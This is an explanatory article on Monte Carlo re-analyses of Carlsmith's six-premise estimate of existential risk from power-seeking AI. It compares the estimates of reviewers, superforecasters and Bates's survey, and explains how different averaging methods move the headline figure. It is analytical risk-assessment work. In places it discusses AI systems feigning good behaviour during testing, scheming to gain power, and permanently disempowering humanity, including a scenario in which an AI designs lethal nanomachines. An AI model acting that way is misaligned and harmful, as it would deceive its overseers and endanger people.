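# Monte Carlo re-analyses of Carlsmith's six-premise argument on power-seeking AI

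## What is the six-premise argument, and what did it estimate?

Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will seek power for themselves, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future to them. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks this worry into six premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to reach about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070. Other analysts have since kept his premises, replaced his single numbers with the spread of estimates from reviewers or survey respondents, and had a computer repeat the multiplication thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produced typical risks near or below 2%. Whether the lower figure is a better estimate or mostly an effect of how the analysts averaged depends on the details of both calculations.

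Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that counts risks from advanced AI among its causes. His announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, places the work within the organisation's "Worldview Investigations" project, which studied large, debatable questions that affect where its money should go. He added that the views were his own, not the institution's, and that they were rough and unstable. He gave numbers mainly because he thought them better than a phrase like "significant risk", since a reader who disagrees can point to the step where the disagreement starts.

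Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but people could also survive and permanently lose that potential. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The main arguments don't depend on that date, and he notes that a later one would raise the probabilities.

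### The premises and the multiplication

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment.

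A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. The worry applies only to systems with all three properties. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any objective, and a capable planner that understands this has a reason to pursue them, whatever its designers wanted.

The table lists the six premises in plain words, with the probabilities Carlsmith gave them in April 2021. The last column shows the running product of those probabilities.

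| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
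| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous harm, say over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines is a personal forecast. It draws on work by his colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put more than 65% on "transformative" AI by 2070, and on public forecasts and expert surveys. He didn't trust the surveys much, because the experts' answers varied widely with the wording of the question. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".

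Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, companies might build planning, strategically aware systems because the tasks they care about require them, or because the cheapest training methods produce them. The 20% chance he gives this premise of being false mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do those tasks just as well.

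Premise three has the most intricate reasoning and, at 40%, is tied for the lowest probability. It compares the difficulty of building a system that never seeks power in unintended ways on the inputs it meets after deployment with the difficulty of building one that does seek power in such ways but that somebody still wants to use. Carlsmith expects full control over an AI's objectives to be very hard, because current training selects for good measured behaviour and gives developers no direct control over the goals behind it. But developers might not need full control. They could limit what a system can do and what situations it encounters, and ordinary testing should expose many dangerous systems before release, unless those systems successfully feign good behaviour. He considers such deception possible but "fairly specific", and isn't sure how common it would be.

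Carlsmith's estimate rises back to 65% for premise four because harm becomes much more likely once premises two and three hold. Somebody is then probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to deploy, and the least careful developers put pressure on the rest. He weighs this against the likelihood that earlier, smaller accidents will prompt a response, and against the self-interest of firms and governments in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes.

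A trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith stresses that damage on this scale is still far from the end of human control. His 40% for premise five reflects the possibility that the world will still respond effectively. He admits that he has thought little about the sixth premise. He gives it 95%, which allows for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

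The multiplication is valid only because each number answers a conditional question. The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given the first*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The same rule applies to six claims. The 65% on premise four is Carlsmith's probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, and safe ones are much harder to make than unsafe ones that are still tempting to use. On his numbers, the overall probability of such damage is about 13.5%, assuming it can't happen unless the first three premises hold. Using 13.5% for premise four instead of 65% would count the doubts about those premises twice and lower the final estimate from 5.1% to 1.1%.

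People may also struggle to imagine what they would believe after learning that premises one to three had come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. Carlsmith says this may have biased his own figures, and he includes an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises as a partial check.

### How firmly Carlsmith held the number

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his figures "very lightly" and calls them subjective and unstable. One problem is the wording of the premises, which he considers too loose for anything like a prediction market. It is unclear, for example, what counts as a "strong" incentive or as "much harder", so two people who give different probabilities for premise three may have different claims in mind. This matters more for the re-analyses than for Carlsmith's own estimate, because they pool answers from many people, while a single person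 can keep to one interpretation throughout.

Carlsmith also tried extreme inputs. Low-end guesses for every premise gave a product of around 0.1%, and high-end guesses gave around 40%. This 400-fold range doesn't require an outlandish answer on any single premise, since six premises at 32% each multiply to about 0.1%, and six at 86% each to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind that day.

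Two further doubts led Carlsmith to lower his estimate. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of this type usually turn out wrong. He also discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it. He says he tried, hazily, to work both points into his probabilities, so the 5% already includes a rough, intuitive discount for overconfidence.

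The product of the six probabilities is strictly a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true. A lab might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident, or a system too limited to count as APS might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" to cover such cases, an adjustment he calls unprincipled and smaller than the noise in the estimate. This would raise his 2021 estimate from 5% to about 6% or 7%, though nearly everyone quotes the 5%.

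In a March 2022 talk to a Harvard student group, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, and now put the overall probability somewhere above 10%. He gave no new figures for individual premises, saying he hadn't "really pinned down" his current estimates. Notes he added to the report in May 2022 put the overall probability at more than 10%, again without a breakdown.

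Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a shorter version of the report as a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection. Its conclusion, quoted in the announcement, describes the steps in words. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents become feasible in his lifetime, expects strong incentives, and finds it plausible that alignment is difficult, that people deploy the systems anyway, and that containment fails. He gives a number only for the total, which is still "greater than 10%". Neither the talk nor this conclusion gives six new probabilities, so retracing his arithmetic requires the 2021 set, even though it no longer matches his stated view.

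Modest changes to several premises would have doubled Carlsmith's estimate. If premises two to five each rose by about a fifth, to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, while the first and last stayed the same, the product would be 10.4%. These numbers are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own. Modest shifts in the same direction compound across several premises, whether they raise or lower the estimate.

### From single numbers to distributions

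Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, such as his 40% for premise three, is a point estimate, meaning a single number for an uncertain quantity. A distribution covers a range of values and assigns a weight to each. If ten people estimate the probability of premise three, and two answer 10%, five answer 40% and three answer 80%, the distribution of their answers gives those values weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

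Multiplying distributions by hand is awkward, so it is usually done with Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws one value at random from the distribution for each premise, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats. With two premises, for example, drawing 10% and 50% gives a risk of 5%, and drawing 80% and 50% in the next round gives 40%. After thousands of rounds, the recorded results form a distribution of the overall risk.

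To report a single risk, the analyst has to boil that distribution down, and there is more than one way to do it. Take three simulated risks of 1%, 10% and 40%:

- The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, (1 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 17%.
- The median is the value in the middle, with half the results below it and half above. Here it is 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds takes a detour. Turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.010, 0.111 and 0.667. Average the logarithms of the odds, which comes to the same thing as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root. The result is odds of about 0.091, or a probability of 8.3%.

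The highest of these summaries is twice the lowest, though all of them use the same data. The one large value, 40%, raises the mean considerably, but increasing it to 90% would leave the median at 10%.

In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions a rough simulation of his own, built in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that does this kind of sampling. It drew a probability for each premise from a range between a low and a high value. The results were spread somewhat more narrowly than his 0.1% to 40%, as expected, because a result near either extreme requires low values, or high ones, for nearly every premise in the same round. That rarely happens when each premise is drawn separately. But Carlsmith noted that the sampling missed certain correlations. A person who thinks alignment is very hard may well also expect more accidents and a weaker response to them, and separate draws don't account for that.

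When a member of the Harvard audience asked how certain he was of his estimate, Carlsmith replied that there is "something a little weird" about putting error bars on a subjective probability. A probability of 5% already expresses uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, so a range around it has to describe something else, such as how much one person's judgement varies from week to week or how much people disagree. Reviewers of his report disagreed widely, he told the audience, with some putting the chance of doom by 2070 at 70% or 80% and others putting it very low.

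The re-analyses mostly treat the range in that last sense, as disagreement between people. They keep the six premises, with few or no changes, and the rule for multiplying their probabilities, but replace each of Carlsmith's single numbers with a distribution built from other people's answers. The result is a distribution of risks, and the headline figure depends on whose answers are used and which average is reported.

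## What numbers did reviewers and superforecasters give for each premise?

Open Philanthropy collected the first outside estimates in 2021, when it sent Carlsmith's draft to a group of readers with a 20-question questionnaire. Six questions asked for the probability of a premise, with the earlier premises stated as conditions. Another asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises hold. The rest asked for comments on the report or for permission to publish the answers.

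The instructions asked only for rough numbers, and a footnote explained them in terms of bets. For example, if you would rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on 1 than on a certain person becoming president, with a $10,000 prize either way, you give that person less than a 10% chance.

Carlsmith published twelve reviews, most of them from 2021. Four are by philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI safety, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". Two reviewers are anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Lifland's review came in 2022, and Carlsmith added Levinstein's in 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it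 public.

The reviewers could see Carlsmith's numbers, both in the report and near the end of the form, which may have moved some answers closer to his. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises two, three and four, so half the probabilities in his row of the table below are Carlsmith's.

Some reviewers also had trouble with how Carlsmith divided the argument. Garfinkel (*Alignment report reviewer questions*) answered every question but found premises four and five hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, and these would indicate very different levels of danger from the systems. He would rather have skipped premise four and estimated disempowerment directly.

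Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix instead of the six premises. This version leaves out incentives and merges everything after alignment difficulty into one step. Wallace gave no figure for premise six, and the computer scientist gave none for premise three. The table marks these gaps with a dash and is ordered from the lowest to the highest overall estimate.

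| Reviewer | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. $1 trillion of harm | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
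| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
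| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for premises 4 to 6 together | – | – | >77% |

Most of the overall figures are the product of the six answers in the row. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%, partly because he suspected that splitting a claim into many steps biases the result downwards. Lifland's 30% is the product of his answers, and he gave 35% to 40% for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI. Garfinkel later wrote that his 0.4% had surprised him, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

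Carlsmith notes in his spreadsheet that the computer scientist may have misread the premise on catastrophe, and that their first answer could mean either 99% or 0.99%.

The twelve overall figures have a median of just under 3% and an arithmetic mean of about 17%. Lifland's, Kokotajlo's and Soares's figures account for most of that mean, but the median would be the same if all three had answered 10%.

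### The lowest and highest estimates

Thorstad's 0.00002% is about one in five million. It is that low almost entirely because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given 50% for both and kept his other answers the same, his product would have been about 1%.

In his review, he asked for a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore seek it. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in full in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the stronger claim that many agents would pursue it. Carlsmith's argument needs the even stronger claim that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he says he wouldn't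 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. For example, one game-playing agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples involve very simple systems and show far less misalignment than the argument needs. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

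I doubt this supports a number as low as 0.1%.

A model's answer to a direct question is evidence that it knows the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do while pursuing a long-term goal. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish the strong claim. The lack of an argument for a premise is a reason to doubt it, but assigning it a probability of one in a thousand requires positive evidence that it is false.

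Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for his three premises, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that too low. He believes that making an AI system defer to humans "all the way down" would take a mastery of its inner workings that researchers are far from having. He also expects that a system that reasons well enough could design nanomachines capable of killing everyone, and could hire people over the internet to do the physical work. On this view, an AI could do enormous damage and still be stopped only within a narrow range of ability, so humanity would get few useful warnings. Most of his hope that humanity survives to 2070 comes from the chance that such systems arrive later than he expects.

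Carlsmith questioned how sudden the jump in ability would be. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved over decades, and he thought "almost" working nanotechnology might also be useful. Soares answered that getting 90% of the way to a design might allow many impressive things but wouldn't save 90% of the world.

### Where the reviewers disagree most

The argument multiplies the premises' probabilities, so the ratio between two answers matters more than the gap in percentage points. Moving from 80% to 40% halves the product, and so does moving from 2% to 1%. The next table compares the ten reviewers who used Carlsmith's premises and gave exact figures, so it excludes Soares and the computer scientist. Wallace is missing from the last row.

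| Premise | Lowest | Median | Highest | Highest divided by lowest | Same ratio without Thorstad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 10% | 65% | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 57.5% | 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| 4. $1 trillion of harm | 10% | 64% | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% | 57% | 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
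| 6. Catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 98% | 2 | 2 |

Reviewers mostly agree that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems and that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Their answers vary most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but the extreme ratios there come from Thorstad alone. Without him, the ratios are largest for feasibility and for a trillion dollars of harm. The low answer on harm also comes from one reviewer, the anonymous engineer, who expects early warnings and feedback to prevent serious failures. The disagreement about feasibility is broader. Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all give 30% or less, while four of the ten reviewers give 75% or more.

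Garfinkel called alignment difficulty his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He thinks developers could consistently penalise violence and coercion during training, and that a system could then have flawed goals without seeking power. For example, a system might learn to avoid both violence and the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building it might walk through other fire exits, which would be misaligned, but it would still refrain from violence. Garfinkel also points out that some failures are natural for a technology and others aren't. Planes crash, but ordinary ways of making trousers don't produce exploding trousers. He considers it an open question whether an AI catastrophe is more like a plane crash or exploding trousers.

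Carlsmith liked the trousers example, but he worried less about developers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding a system that behaved well only to gain power later. He feared this would strengthen the system's scheming.

Aschenbrenner gave the disempowerment premise 20% because he expects misaligned systems to emerge in a world full of other AI systems, rival companies and rival armies. He argues that competition already keeps powerful, badly motivated actors such as China and Amazon in check. Carlsmith replied that competition among humans has done little to protect chimpanzees, and that competition among AI systems protects people only if people, with the tools they can control, remain strong enough to compete.

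Aschenbrenner's row also shows a problem with loosely worded premises, because he may have counted the same doubt twice. He wrote that for premise five he was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic, but he gave catastrophe only 50% in premise six. If catastrophe were nearly certain on his narrower reading of disempowerment, his total would be about 1%, twice the figure he reported.

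The reviewers also doubt different premises. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070, but gives 95% for enormous harm if the first three premises hold. The engineer gives only 10% for that harm, but 90% for disempowerment if it occurs. A simulation that draws each premise's probability separately can combine Wallace's doubt about feasibility with the engineer's doubt about harm, although neither person holds both. Even without Thorstad, the lowest answers to each premise multiply to 0.0075%, about one-fiftieth of the lowest overall figure from any of the remaining nine. The highest answers multiply to 57%, not far above the 44% from Kokotajlo's own answers. Mixing people's answers can therefore lower the minimum proportionally much more than it raises the maximum.

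### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have the report reviewed by "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, working alone, filled in nearly the same questionnaire in September 2022. Good Judgment listed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It also asked them whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the risk directly.

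The company then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers. Other superforecasters could also join. The company reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023. Its final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts at that point.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
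| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. The superforecasters are more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous systems will be possible, but less confident that such systems will do great harm. The larger disagreement is over the last two premises. Carlsmith's probability that such harm leads to permanent disempowerment is eight times the superforecasters',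 and his probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe is more than twice theirs.

#### Why 0.2%, 1% and 6% can all come from the same exercise

The 0.2% is the product of the median answers for each premise, and may not be any forecaster's own estimate. The 1% is the median answer to the question about overall risk. The two can differ even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But if each person multiplies their own two answers, the results are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

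The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median overall forecast. In September 2022 it was about 0.9%, roughly three times the overall forecast of 0.3%. By May 2023 it was a fifth of the overall forecast. The product is therefore an unreliable estimate of what the group believes.

Some forecasters also gave overall estimates that were far from the product of their six answers. One AI expert answered 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but the six answers multiply to less than 0.01%. This forecaster may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises, which would count the same doubts repeatedly. Another expert's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Both examples come from the September 2022 answers, so they don't show how much of the final gap comes from answering this way.

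Good Judgment asked the forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, and to estimate the probability that by 2200 humanity would go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed because it had lost control of AGI. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, their 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, covers an extra 130 years, and doesn't require his six premises to hold.

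The forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying this by 6% gives roughly a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and loss of control leads to catastrophe by 2200. This is still above 1%, but the longer period and wider range of scenarios could plausibly explain the difference. The 2.4% is only a guide because it is the product of two medians.

The 40% for AGI also seems odd given the 80% for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith noted that the two are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure that this justified so large a gap.

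#### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith said the results had moved him somewhat, but not heavily. The reviewers' written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' bare numbers, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer on premise six, which he considers largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% on that premise with his own 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

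He did accept that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view, lower numbers had to make him at least somewhat less confident.

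## How did "Dissolving AI Risk" arrive at 1.6%?

Carlsmith's reviewers each gave one set of probabilities. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people and shuffled their answers into 5,000 new sets, each a possible forecast. Multiplying the group's average answers gives an 18.7% risk of a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control. Averaging the shuffled forecasts, using the geometric mean of their odds, gives 1.6%.

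Alex Bates, a health economist, posted the essay under the name Froolow. He warned readers that some of his AI vocabulary was probably a decade old, and said his point was mainly statistical. He argued that people have poor intuitions about long chains of uncertain probabilities, and that methods routine in cost-effectiveness research would correct them.

### The contest question

Bates wrote the essay for a contest announced in September 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered large prizes for work that changed its views on AI. Among other questions, the fund asked how likely humanity would be to go extinct, or drastically curtail its future potential, because it lost control of AGI, if AGI were developed by 2070. AGI here meant AI that transforms the world about as much as if computer programs could do every human job for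 $25 an hour or less.

The fund's own answer was 15%. It promised $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, explained that 15% was his personal probability, meaning that he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against at those odds. He considered Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises "pretty reasonable", though he thought the total might be somewhat low. He said he would probably change his estimate if someone convinced him that the premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities.

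Carlsmith's argument was therefore a natural place to start, but Bates also searched the archives of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often discuss AI risk, for another model that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability. He found none, though he did find ten reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's model. Readers of the forum pointed him to about twenty estimates of individual steps, but no other complete model.

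### A survey with different premises

Bates couldn't reuse the reviewers' numbers directly because the Future Fund's question was different from Carlsmith's. He wrote six questions of his own, with three main changes. He told respondents to assume that AGI is invented, which removes Carlsmith's first premise. He dropped the 2070 deadline for the catastrophe. He also added a question about whether people would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, because the fund was asking about loss of control, not misuse.

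The table lists his questions beside Carlsmith's premises. "Aligned" means a system reliably does what its developers intend. The averages are geometric means of odds.

| Bates's question, assuming the ones above it | Closest premise in Carlsmith | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. There will be strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real-world tasks | 2 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
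| 2. At first, aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 3 | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody will deliberately give AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | None | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI will encounter "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 4, roughly | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| 5. AGI will gain enough power to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 5 | 57.0% | 75.9% |
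| 6. That would be an existential catastrophe | 6 | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The misuse question lowers the product for all respondents from 29.9% to 18.7%. Carlsmith's premises are already about systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, though Bates thought the model didn't separate misuse from loss of control. The extra step also rules out any risk from loss of control in futures where somebody misuses AGI this badly, but people could misuse one system and lose control of another.

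Bates's fourth question is probably easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's fourth premise. Bates asked only whether AGI will get the power to do a lot of damage, while Carlsmith asked whether AI systems will actually do more than $1 trillion in damage. This may partly explain why the respondents averaged 85% and Carlsmith gave 65%.

The self-described experts' answers implied a higher overall risk than the whole group's, 29.6% compared with 18.7%, mainly because of the question on disempowerment. Replacing the whole group's figure for that question with the experts' 75.9% raises the product to 24.9%. That is somewhat more than half of the difference, although Bates said the question appeared to drive almost all of it. Most of the rest comes from the misuse question, where the experts also gave a higher figure. Bates suspected a selection effect, since people who find AI very worrying have more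 reason to become experts on it. He used all 42 respondents for his main result, partly because he had no objective definition of an expert and partly because the whole group's total was closer to the Future Fund's 15%.

Bates took the closeness of 18.7% and 23.2% as a sign that the answers were consistent. But both figures are group averages, so their closeness doesn't show that each person's six answers multiply to that person's own overall estimate. For some of Good Judgment's superforecasters, the product was far from the overall estimate.

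#### Problems with the data

The respondents came from LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Worry about AI is common in all three communities, so the sample is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Bates meant to include the AI Alignment Forum, a more technical site, but misread his notes.

Bates acknowledged other faults in the survey. Some respondents disagreed about what "aligned" meant. The questions didn't say whether to assume that nothing else, such as a pandemic or a war, destroys humanity first, and Bates thought this made the answers slightly too high on average. The form also accepted only one number per answer, so a few people couldn't express their more complicated beliefs. For example, someone might think a step is either very likely or very unlikely, depending on some unknown fact.

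Unlike the Future Fund, the survey also didn't require people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Seven respondents expected it later and three expected it in exactly 2070. Bates kept all ten because their answers didn't differ significantly from the others'.

"Dissolving AI Risk" made one change to the respondents' estimates, replacing every 100% with 99% and every 0% with 1%. Odds can't represent complete certainty, and the replacement also reflects an assumption that people who wrote 100% meant "almost completely certain". As an odd result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Replacing 0% matters more, because a single 0% would have made every product that included it zero.

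### The method from the Fermi paradox

The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should produce many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?"

People often discuss it using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, N, by multiplying seven factors:

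N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets where life begins (f_l), the fraction of those where intelligence develops (f_i), and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable (f_c). L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts.

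Most authors use a single number for each term of the Drake equation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice largely creates the paradox, because it treats very uncertain quantities as if scientists knew them exactly.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation around a star, and each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But when they drew all nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

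The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions. The draws are independent, so the average product is still 0.1 to the ninth power. In the random version, however, the median number is only about 9, and the roughly 2% of draws that give more than a thousand civilisations keep the average at 100. An empty galaxy is then quite likely despite the high average.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published estimates and used them to make what they called synthetic point estimates. They picked one published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied the picks to get a new estimate of N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Repeating this gave a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of the synthetic estimates were below one. Among the estimates of N that researchers had published, 64% were above 100.

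The three authors also repeated the exercise with distributions based on their own reading of the science. This gave N a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance of being below one. Most of the extra uncertainty came from the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet, for which they used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even when they gave every other factor its most optimistic published value, there was a 41% chance that N was below one. They concluded that nobody should be surprised that we see no signs of other civilizations.

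Bates thought AI risk had the features that made this method useful: analysts estimate it by multiplying conditional probabilities, they are very uncertain about those probabilities, and one possible outcome is enormously different from all the others. He conceded that the uncertainty about AI probably spans fewer orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty, where their estimates differed by a factor of 800, or about three orders of magnitude, compared with dozens for the origin of life.

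Another difference is that the Drake equation estimates a number of civilisations, not a probability. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that this number is effectively zero, which depends on the low end of the distribution. Each of Bates's products is already a probability of catastrophe, so it is much less clear that the low end should get the same emphasis. Critics of the essay focused on this choice of average.

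### The 5,000 forecasts

Bates made his synthetic point estimates in the same way, using a spreadsheet that picked one survey answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers. One estimate might combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment and a third's view of disempowerment. With 42 answers to each question, there would be about 5.5 billion possible combinations, and Bates sampled 5,000.

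The results were very spread out:

- The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.
- The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.
- About half of the forecasts were below 3%.
- About 5% of the forecasts were 50% or higher.

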